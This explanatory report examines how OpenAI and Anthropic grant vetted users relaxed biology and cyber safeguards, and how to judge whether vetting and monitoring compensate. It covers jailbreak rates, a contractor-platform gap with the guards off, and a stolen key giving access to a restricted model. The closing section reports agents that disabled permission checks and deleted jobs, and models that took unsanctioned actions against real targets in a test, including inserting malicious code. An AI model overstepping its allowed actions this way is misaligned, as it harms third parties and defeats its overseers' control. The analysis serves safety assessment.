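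Anthropic now directs life scientists who want these advanced capabilities to its Life Sciences Verification Program. It covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and offers more permissive safeguards for biology. This wording suggests that some participants get weaker safeguards rather than none, which would leave the worst requests blocked. Because these routes are open, February's "few hundred" is not a reliable estimate of how many people hold exemptions now.

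### A vaccine company applies

Suppose a vaccine company with 3,000 staff uses Claude throughout its business, and 120 of its scientists need an exemption. The breakdown below, also hypothetical, shows how the published steps would narrow the request.

| Group | Staff | Typical use of Claude | Exemption needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, sales and administration | 2,350 | Contracts, batch records, forecasts | No |
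| Clinical and regulatory staff | 380 | Trial reports, summaries of side effects | No |
| Other researchers | 150 | Statistics, general laboratory questions | No, a weaker model is good enough |
| Virology and antigen design | 120 | Growing and weakening the vaccine virus, mapping antibody targets | Yes |

The company first has to decide whether it wants an exemption. It could collect a month of blocked requests and try them on a model without the stronger safeguards. If the 150 other researchers get adequate answers this way but the 120 virologists do not, the company has evidence that the virologists need an exemption. It should ask for the least capable model that can do their work, since a more capable one would add risk without helping them.

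If a company applying for an exemption has been a customer for two years, Anthropic can examine its record. A company that signed up last week would probably have been ineligible under the 2025 rules because it lacked an established relationship with Anthropic. It could then work with the classifiers on until it had a record, or look for another route, such as a grant programme.

A licensed vaccine and a history of inspections would be good evidence that a vaccine company is legitimate, although Anthropic has not published which documents it accepts. Security could be harder to establish. If all the company's scientists reached Claude through an internal tool with a single shared key, an exemption for that key would cover anyone who could open the tool, which would defeat the purpose of exempting individuals. Anthropic could refuse the exemption or wait until the company had given each scientist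 a separate account.

**The harm test.** Twelve of the 120 study which mutations might let the virus escape existing immunity, so that the company can update its vaccine in time. Their results would also interest someone trying to make a vaccine fail. Anthropic could exempt all 120, reject the application, or exempt the other 108 and consider the twelve separately. The published criteria don't determine which option to choose, but the last would be the most cautious one that still lets most of the work proceed.

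Under the rules before November 2025, Anthropic could have exempted all 3,000 employees. Exempting only 120 cuts the number of exempt accounts by 96%. If thieves were equally likely to break into any account, the danger from theft would fall by the same proportion. The danger from insiders would fall by less, because the 120 include the people best able to misuse the answers, who have virology training and access to a laboratory.

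If a scientist moves to the marketing department after being exempted and no longer needs access, the company ought to tell Anthropic, but Anthropic has not published any rule on how soon, or said whether exemptions expire. If another scientist starts asking about a toxin unrelated to vaccines, Anthropic could turn the classifiers back on for that account while it asks for an explanation. If Anthropic found that the company had gone back to sharing a key, the company itself would be at fault, and Anthropic would have good reason to suspend all 120 exemptions.

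### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic has published the headings of its criteria but not the full criteria. Outsiders do not know what counts as basic security, how much past misconduct disqualifies an applicant, or how Anthropic weighs a project's value against the harm it might enable. Anthropic says it redacted details of the vetting to protect public safety. This reason is fair for some details, since an attacker who knew exactly which documents and answers would satisfy the reviewers could prepare them in advance.

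That reason applies less well to refusal rates, which Anthropic has not published either. Outsiders could learn from them whether the vetting turns anyone away, while an attacker would gain little from knowing that Anthropic had rejected, say, 30 of 200 applications. A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that reviewers approve almost everyone or that unsuitable organisations seldom apply. Publishing the reasons for refusal and the number of exemptions later withdrawn would help distinguish between these explanations.

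Anthropic has also not said how many reviewers there are, who employs them or whether they include virologists. Their expertise matters most for the harm test, because someone without a background in virology could not easily tell routine vaccine work from a dangerous experiment with a similar description. It is unclear whether the reviewers report to the staff responsible for safety or to those who sell Claude to the customers seeking exemptions.

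Anthropic has published far more evidence about its guards than about its vetting. In one public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of the guards on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. The Safeguards Report's section on effectiveness describes no comparable test of the vetting, such as submitting applications from bogus companies. Anthropic judged it unlikely that an attacker would exploit an exemption, but outsiders have to take most of that judgement on trust. Constantin reports that by August 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the Risk Report.

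## How cybersecurity users are sorted into tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic accept a much wider range of applicants for cybersecurity exemptions than for biology ones, largely because much of defenders' routine work requires an attacker's skills. Security teams often have to write code that exploits a flaw to find out how serious it is, and companies hire penetration testers to break into their own networks. A cautious safeguard blocks both. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's public models stop most cyber work.

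Defenders also far outnumber the researchers who handle dangerous pathogens. Every bank, hospital and water utility runs software that someone has to protect, and much of that software contains open-source code maintained by volunteers.

Both companies also believed that time was short. When OpenAI started its programme, it expected many developers to offer models with strong cyber abilities soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. It wanted defenders to have the tools first. Even a few months' head start is valuable, because a software maker can send a fix to all its users as soon as it has written one.

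### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated as highly capable at cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI protected the model with refusal training and classifiers, which it expected to interrupt some honest users.

The pilot had three routes. Individuals could verify their identity by submitting a photo of a government-issued ID to Persona, an identity-checking service (Willison, 2026). Companies could request access for their teams. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. Users on the first two routes got looser safeguards on models that OpenAI already offered. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing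 on all three routes.

On 14 April, OpenAI announced plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it did not say how many people it had already admitted. It also added higher tiers for members willing to give further proof that they worked in cyber defence. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a permissive model, though at first OpenAI offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI wanted to choose members by objective criteria and automate the checks over time, because it thought that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate.

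Most of the first participants OpenAI named were large organizations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17, including eight banks and investment firms (such as JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock) and technology companies such as Cisco and Nvidia. OpenAI also gave four specialist security firms free credits for its models, and let government testers in the US and UK evaluate GPT-5.4-Cyber.

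In May, OpenAI offered the next permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing. OpenAI continued to block help with evading detection and maintaining access to a compromised system, even for members with loosened classifiers.

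### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

The programme is now part of Daybreak, a line of security products that OpenAI launched in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak as a more open, though still controlled, alternative to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removed the filters that screened cybersecurity requests to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but left the models' refusal training in place. Daybreak Red offered models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to perform better at some tasks, such as finding unknown flaws.

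OpenAI compared the tiers using requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. By this measure, an attacker would gain almost nothing by lying to get into Blue, but would meet few refusals in Red.

But the test covers only the more sensitive requests. In OpenAI's comparison in May, GPT-5.5 wrote an exploit for a published flaw with only its filters loosened. An impostor with Blue access might therefore get help attacking unpatched systems.

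The table shows the main rules in late November 2026.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults and organisations | Organisations only |
| Checks on individuals | ID, paid plan, hardware security key | Not applicable |
| Checks on organisations | Review of identity, security capabilities and intended work | Separate approval, with stronger verification and access controls |
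| Safeguards lifted | Some refusals on slightly older general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Some refusals on the newest general models; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Intended work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research |

The hardware key, a physical device needed to sign in, protects an individual's account from someone who has stolen only the password. OpenAI warns that completing every step does not guarantee approval. After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator must enable the exemption for chosen staff or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app, users must also switch it on before making a request, so the ordinary safeguards still apply to their other work.

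Members of both tiers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also forbids them to share or resell their access, or to build it into anything their customers use. Some safeguards stay on even in the Red tier. OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and a verified security setup. Organisations can connect their own software to the model only from approved network addresses.

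OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This last factor requires judging whose work matters most, which is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria OpenAI wanted in April.

Blue is also less useful to independent researchers than it was in August. It doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, and for some slightly earlier models it loosens them only if the user belongs to an organisation with Red approval. Since individuals can't apply for Red, independent researchers generally get exemptions only on models that OpenAI has already superseded.

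OpenAI is more selective in the life sciences, where its Life Science Research Special Access Program is open only to institutions it has chosen.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number of partners at about 40, while SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) put it at about 50, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June Anthropic added 150 more, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications.

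The case for starting with such companies is that their repairs protect many other people. If Google fixes a flaw in its browser, a small business that uses the browser benefits without an exemption of its own. But such repairs don't fix software that only the small business uses, or its badly configured network.

Anthropic intended the short list to be temporary. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Glasswing gave defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

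### What Fable 5 blocks

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said that it did not yet have cyber safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-class models and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. The safeguards would have to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic made the release possible by accepting less precise safeguards, which blocked a large amount of legitimate work.

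*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the four categories that Anthropic published in July. By then, Anthropic had restored Fable 5 after a government suspension. The suspension ended sooner for trusted users of Mythos 5, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026).

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
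|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage, malware delivery | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, attacks on passwords | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Generally allow |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, incident response | Allow |

Restrictions on the second category cause the most trouble for defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the blocked actions are routine for professional testers, and said it would restrict them until stronger controls could limit access to trusted users. It also set the classifiers to block any request they could not clearly identify as safe, so some harmless work in the lower categories is also blocked.

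In August Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's abilities without giving users direct access to the model. Its Claude Security product could now use Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and list flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. The customer could not ask the model for anything else, such as a working exploit. Anthropic argued that users who receive only specific outputs pose much less risk than users who can steer the model. That seems right for patches, but a list of severe flaws would also help an intruder who uploaded stolen code, so the arrangement still depends on customers owning the code they scan.

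### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced Glasswing and its older verification scheme, which had one level of access, with an expanded Cyber Verification Program that has three tiers. All three include Anthropic's Mythos models, but the safeguards vary by tier. The table lists the rules as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
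| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity or business verification, description of the work, account security | Evidence of expertise, background checks, company-controlled devices | Proof of authority to test such systems, and review with the US government |
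| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It doesn't loosen its biology safeguards for members, and it generally requires them to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

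Applicants for Red Team Access must show that they are professionals. An established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers, and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is better evidence of purpose than a certificate, although Anthropic relies on the company's own statement. Organisations also attest to their own security controls.

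An applicant for Specialized Access must also explain what it can't do in the Red Team tier. This revives the test of need from Anthropic's 2023 framework. But Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring new approval for the models it offered at the time, so these earliest partners didn't have to show that need.

At the other end of the programme, Defense Access on Claude's Team plan applies to every user in the organisation, including any who do no security work. The more expensive Enterprise plan lets an administrator assign cyber access by role, which is safer if the administrator chooses carefully. In biology, Anthropic no longer grants large organisations exemptions that cover all their users.

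In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By December, its target for Red Team Access was two weeks, and high demand was causing further delays. Anthropic has not said in its announcements how many organisations it has admitted.

Small organisations can also benefit through a security firm. A member firm with separate approval may let its staff use Claude to work for clients. The clients receive finished reports or repairs and never prompt the model.

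### Promote, manage or deny

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 proposal on AI for cyber defenders, provides a way to compare these programmes. It recommends differential access, distributing AI tools so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. A developer first assesses how dangerous the model is, then assesses each group of defenders on their maturity (how securely and effectively they could use the model) and their criticality (how much other people depend on them).

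The paper describes three approaches, which a developer can combine:

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them openly or encourages defenders to adopt them, for example with subsidies.
- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer verifies users, controls what each can do and gives priority to some defenders.
- **Deny by Default** suits the highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give an attacker the power of a state. Only a few selected defenders get access, under continuous monitoring. In the most extreme form, only the developer and governments do.

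The two companies now use elements of all three.

| Programme | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's subsidies for essential services; Anthropic's free scans of open-source code | Promote Access |
| Early Trusted Access for Cyber; Daybreak Blue; Defense Access | Manage Access |
| Daybreak Red; Red Team Access | Stricter Manage Access |
| Early Project Glasswing; GPT-6 Cyber; Specialized Access | Deny by Default |
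| Claude Security with Mythos 5 | Deny by Default for the model, wider access to its results |

The last combination follows the paper's suggestion that developers who deny direct access could distribute tools with reduced capabilities. General users of Fable 5 get something similar, the public model with its most dangerous cyber abilities blocked.

The paper also shows that verification has a limit, since a hospital with one overworked technician could pass every identity check and still be unable to use the model. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for such defenders, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. In October Anthropic (2026) announced a programme to send engineers to work with people protecting infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

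### Broad access or a short list

OpenAI presented its April expansion as the fairer approach. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters, according to Axios. The criticism applies most directly to Anthropic's Glasswing, which gave selected security companies a model that their excluded competitors could not buy. But OpenAI also decides who may use its most permissive models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage, giving both companies a new kind of power over the industry.

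OpenAI's programme helps small defenders less than Matin's statement suggests. An independent researcher can get Blue, but only large or specialised organisations are likely to get the newest cyber models. Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. Within six months, it went from working with a few dozen chosen partners to running a programme that anyone on a paid plan can apply to, and the lowest tier includes its newest Mythos model. Individuals may now choose between the programmes based more on which safeguards each company loosens than on which company claims to be more open.

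The objection to broad access is that some applicants will lie. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse. It is unclear how much misuse the checks let through, because neither company says in its announcements how many applicants it has rejected or members it has expelled.

A short list of organisations may also give access to more people than a long list of individuals. If one in a thousand people with access intended harm, a programme for 5,000 individuals would include about five attackers, while 200 organisations that each gave access to 50 employees would include about ten. Employers can supervise their staff and check their backgrounds, so the real rate inside organisations should be lower. Even so, Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users probably matter as much as the number of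 organisations it admits.

There is good evidence that the models find real flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google, which released a fix. OpenAI also reports finding more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. However, OpenAI's own researchers made these discoveries using expert knowledge and unrestricted access to the model, so the findings don't show how much a small business would gain from Blue.

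Glasswing, the best evidence so far on the short list, has had mixed results. Its partners found many flaws, but Anthropic wrote in October that it had not yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes security experts who think that repairing flaws is now the main bottleneck. If they are right, admitting more people to search for flaws would mostly add to the repairs waiting for overworked maintainers. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, addresses this more directly, since one of its three purposes is to pay for patching flaws in widely used projects.

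## Judging whether the replacement controls are as strong

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lift a safeguard for trusted users only if other controls gave equivalent assurance, but the policy did not specify how to measure equivalence. An assessor can estimate the risk from the number of exempted users, the share of them who are dangerous, and the chance that a dangerous user succeeds. Nobody can measure the share who are dangerous with any precision, so this calculation can't settle whether an exemption is sound. But it can show how much vetting has to achieve once a safeguard is lifted, and which of a developer's claims an assessor can test.

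### An equal-assurance test

The expected number of harmful successes among N users over a year is N × m × s. Here m is the share of accounts controlled by someone who wants to do serious harm, either a malicious user or an attacker who has taken over the account, and s is the chance that such a person gets sustained harmful help before the developer stops them.

The risk from a single account is m × s. Assurance per user is equivalent if m × s is no higher for exempted users than for the public. Lifting a guard raises s, so vetting and account security have to lower m by at least the same factor.

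The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. In this example, an attacker controls one public account in a million, and an attacker facing the guards succeeds 5% of the time.

| Group | s | Highest m that passes | m × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, guards on | 0.05 | 1 in 1 million (assumed) | 5 in 100 million |
| Exempted, monitoring stops half of attackers | 0.5 | 1 in 10 million | 5 in 100 million |
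| Exempted, no monitoring | 1 | 1 in 20 million | 5 in 100 million |

If monitoring stops half of the attackers among exempted users, dangerous users have to be ten times rarer in that group than among the public. Without monitoring, they have to be twenty times rarer.

Exemptions can all pass this test and still increase the total risk. Suppose a developer exempts 10,000 scientists, and their m is one in ten million. With the guards on, each posed a risk of 5 in a billion, a tenth of the public average. With the guards off and some monitoring, each poses a risk of 5 in 100 million, which matches the public average and passes. But each scientist is now ten times as risky as before, because vetting selected people who were already safer but didn't make them any safer. The 10,000 exemptions add 0.00045 expected successes a year, or about one every 2,200 years. A million exemptions on the same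 terms would add about one every 22 years.

Account security is different because a hardware key makes an account harder to steal. But the key would have to offset the whole rise in s to keep the total from growing, and it does nothing about dishonest users.

An assessor should therefore ask for the risk per account, the total risk, and a ceiling on N. In February 2026 Anthropic had a ceiling of 10,000 for its largest private customer, but none for government users with security clearances.

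The formula also gives every success the same weight, although a trained virologist with a laboratory could do far more with the answers than a novice. If exempted attackers were three times as likely to use the help to build a weapon, m in the monitored case would have to fall by a factor of 30 instead of 10.

### What an assessor can measure

A clean record is weak evidence that m is low. Suppose 10,000 exempted users go a year without an incident. If m were 3 in 10,000, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the record can't rule out that figure with much confidence. That figure is 3,000 times the tolerable share of one in ten million. To show from experience alone that m is that low, a developer would need about 30 million exempted users to go a year without an incident, and would have to be sure of noticing any that occurred.

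Account theft alone could use up the whole allowance. If attackers stole one in 1,000 exempted accounts each year, and one in 10,000 thieves wanted a weapon rather than free computing, theft would bring m to one in ten million.

The value of m also changes as a developer improves its other defences. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent summary of the report itself, Anthropic expects stealing model weights to become more attractive as it closes other routes to unguarded use. The same reasoning applies to exempted accounts, which are probably easier to steal than weights.

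Professional credentials don't guarantee a low m either. Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). This doesn't establish that they meant harm or held exemptions, but an assessor should not treat a scientific post as proof of good intent.

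The strength of monitoring depends on how quickly the developer notices misuse and how much help the attacker needs. Suppose an attacker needs answers on 30 separate days, and the developer has a 10% chance each day of noticing and closing the account. The attacker's chance of getting through is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, slightly lower than the 5% assumed for the guards. If the daily chance of detection is 2%, the attacker's chance rises to 55%. If the attacker needs only one day, even monitoring with a 10% daily chance of detection fails 90% of the time.

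A guard can block a short attack as well as a long one, but log review needs time to work. Exempted access therefore relies more than ordinary access on Anthropic's assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has no confident view on whether a novice could get enough from a detailed plan made in a single session. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is more worried about this, because an attacker might be missing only one or a few pieces that a single conversation could supply. The objection seems strongest for exempted scientists, who are missing fewer pieces than a novice.

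### Threat variant 4

Anthropic has not published a calculation of this kind for its exemptions. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was not feasible to put confident numbers on the risk of AI helping someone cause a catastrophe. It interpreted the ASL-3 Deployment Standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It then considered seven "threat variants", or ways an attacker might get persistent help with a weapon.

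Anthropic considered the first variant, in which an attacker finds a working jailbreak on the internet, the likeliest. Threat variant 4 is the misuse of a trusted-user exemption. Either Anthropic approves the attacker as a trusted customer, or the attacker exploits another customer's exemption, for example by stealing an API key (a secret code that lets software use the model). Anthropic judged this unlikely because of its vetting process, in which it included three continuing controls:

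- It monitors how trusted customers use the model.
- It watches for leaked API keys.
- It requires trusted users to meet security standards.

Security standards mainly reduce m by making accounts harder to steal. Anthropic also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for leaked keys, especially those of exempted organisations. This can catch a thief who sells or posts a key, but not one who quietly uses it. Neither control does much to stop a dishonest customer whom Anthropic has already approved. Only usage monitoring can do that, so the argument depends heavily on how good the monitoring is.

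There is little published evidence that the replacement controls are as strong. Anthropic's May 2025 report includes a table matching each criterion of the standard to the measures that met it. For trusted users, the table cites only the section on access controls, which consists of two sentences: some users with legitimate business needs get access without the guards, and Anthropic vets them manually. The full internal report contains more detail on sensitive matters, so Anthropic may have made a better case there.

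By February 2026, Anthropic had changed its verdict on variant 4 from "unlikely" to "unlikely, though not implausible". It expected to grant more exemptions over time and said it would have to keep improving its vetting so that the exemptions did not add too much risk. This is a fair summary of the problem with N, although Anthropic gave no figure at which the added risk would become too much.

### Comparing exemptions with jailbreaks

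Anthropic published one number that an assessor can use for comparison. In May 2025 it expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten, and to weaken the model's answers at least somewhat. An attacker relying on them would have access for at most 36 to 73 days a year, while an exempted account has access to full-quality answers all year. If s rises in proportion to days of access, vetting has to make dangerous users at least five to ten times rarer to compensate.

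The comparison depends on an exempted user being able to get past refusal training, which stays in place. Anthropic wrote in the same report that many publicly known jailbreaks could defeat the refusals of most AI models without classifier guards, so an exempted attacker could look one up. Newer models may resist better, but an assessor should not set s far below 1 just because the model still refuses some requests.

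Anthropic's jailbreak estimate now looks too pessimistic. By February 2026, the company knew of no effective universal jailbreak that had become public since it launched the guards in May 2025. The public was probably better protected than Anthropic had predicted, even though the company took longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks it learned of privately and could not tell whether its searches of private forums, which found nothing, had missed any.

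Better public safeguards make equivalence harder to achieve. If jailbreaks were available on only one day in a hundred, dangerous users would have to be a hundred times rarer among exempted customers, rather than five to ten times rarer as before. The exemptions would be no more dangerous than they were, but they would fall further short of a standard that rises as public safeguards improve. A developer that relies on relative assurance should therefore reassess its exemptions whenever it improves its public safeguards.

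### What monitoring remains

In May 2025 Anthropic planned to supplement its guards by reviewing logs later, which it called offline monitoring. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" the monitoring because the results were not actionable enough to make it a priority.

That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic stopped monitoring exempted customers. It had described offline monitoring mainly as a way to find jailbreaks among ordinary users, and in February it still listed monitoring of trusted customers among the controls against variant 4. Offline monitoring also matters more for exempted customers, because it replaces the guards that block most harmful requests from ordinary users. For ordinary users, it is a second check behind those guards.

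Anthropic did not say in February what share of exempted traffic it reviewed, whether people or models did the reviewing, or how quickly it acted on what they found. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic has committed to some monitoring, but not whether s is closer to 0.05 or 1.

The share of traffic that a monitor covers matters a great deal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* has an appendix on monitoring the company's own internal use, which is a different kind of traffic from exempted use. The report says that one monitor covered all of a certain type of output from common coding agents, while another covered only 0.2% of a broad category of internal requests. If a developer sampled exempted traffic at 0.2% and an attacker sent 100 harmful requests, there would be an 82% chance that none of them were checked. At 5%, the chance would be under 1%.

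Anthropic has since begun to rely more on after-the-fact review again. It keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days, aiming to find campaigns made up of requests that look harmless individually. It has also seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several only by looking across many requests. This is good evidence that account theft happens and that log review can catch it. However, February's exemptions were for older Opus and Sonnet models, so an assessor should check whether the retention rule covers those models.

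Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further expansion of offline monitoring to cover most of the company's internal use of frontier models as agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These steps address risks inside the company and don't show that Anthropic reviews exempted customers more closely.

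### The contractor gap

Anthropic's worst known lapse in access control was an 11-month gap in its biology guards on the platforms where contractors help train and test its models by talking to them and rating their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the guards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and the 133 million exchanges in that time averaged about 2,700 per person. Constantin reports that the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate fixed answers.

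The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic kept the transcripts, but the only way to find the harmful ones was to go back through them.

Outside firms, not Anthropic, hired and vetted these people. Anthropic found that many of the firms could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. It conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms. As a red-teamer, paid to try to make the model misbehave, that person would have had an ordinary reason to ask dangerous questions.

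With the guards off and nobody monitoring, s was close to 1 for anyone who could defeat the model's refusals. With the same illustrative m as for the public, 50,000 contractors would produce 0.05 expected successes in a year, compared with 0.0025 if the guards were working. The access was therefore about twenty times as risky as ordinary access, but there was still roughly a 95% chance that no attacker would succeed in a given year, so a year without harm would not have shown that the arrangement was safe.

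The gap ended the month an outside tip led Anthropic to investigate a stolen key on the same platforms. An assessor should ask whether Anthropic found the gap through that investigation or through a routine check, because only a routine check would be evidence that it can find such faults on its own.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed during the affected period for harmful biology. The results were as follows.

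| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

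The review is reassuring about crude misuse, because someone who spent weeks asking openly for help with a weapon would probably have appeared in the 62 transcripts that staff read in full. It is less reassuring about a careful attacker, who could have used a red-teaming job to hide real questions among the test ones. Staff read only 30 red-teaming transcripts, while 378 were flagged. If the 30 came from the 378, finding nothing bad in them is still compatible with up to about 35 bad transcripts in the whole group. The search also covered only what people typed, not what the model answered, so it might have missed someone who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. The argument from short conversations depends on the assumption about sustained help that thezvi disputes.

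Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons. In February it had called this risk very low but not negligible. In August it judged that the risk in February had been low, one step higher. It had found no attacker or victim, but discovering the gap made it think other gaps of this kind were more likely to exist. That is the right reason to revise the estimate, because the gap is stronger evidence about Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems than about the contractors.

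The February report shows how Anthropic missed the problem. It describes regular tests in which Anthropic sent the same prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds, to check that the guards blocked the same content on each. The contractor platforms were not on this list, and Anthropic later wrote that it had not considered them a source of risk. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a period with its output guards down would be worse than one with a public jailbreak. It expected periods without output guards to be rare, but one had already lasted about nine months on the contractor platforms.

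Most of Anthropic's testing could not have revealed the gap either. Its bug bounty, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, had attracted more than 100 active hackers a month, but they were trying to defeat safeguards that were running rather than find places where they were off. Similarly, thezvi argues that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

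### Other failures of vetted access

The outside tip concerned a key from a separate incident. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained it through a flaw in a data collection platform. It gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could access Mythos Preview without biology guards.

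Once it knew, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors obtained no model weights or customer data, and thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. The fast response is creditable, but it came after about two weeks of exposure, so the delay in noticing mattered far more than the speed of the response. A developer that reports only its response times leaves out most of the exposure period. An outsider raised the alarm, which suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring had not detected the problem.

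Without logs, an incident can be impossible to resolve. In a case Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. The contractor review was possible only because the transcripts had survived.

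Harm can also occur when m is zero. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models on a cybersecurity challenge, with safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, ten of 122 runs led to a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Nobody had stolen the account or lied about the purpose. The formula covers only attackers, and vetting users does not restrain the model, so an assessor of a cyber exemption has to consider accidents by autonomous agents separately.

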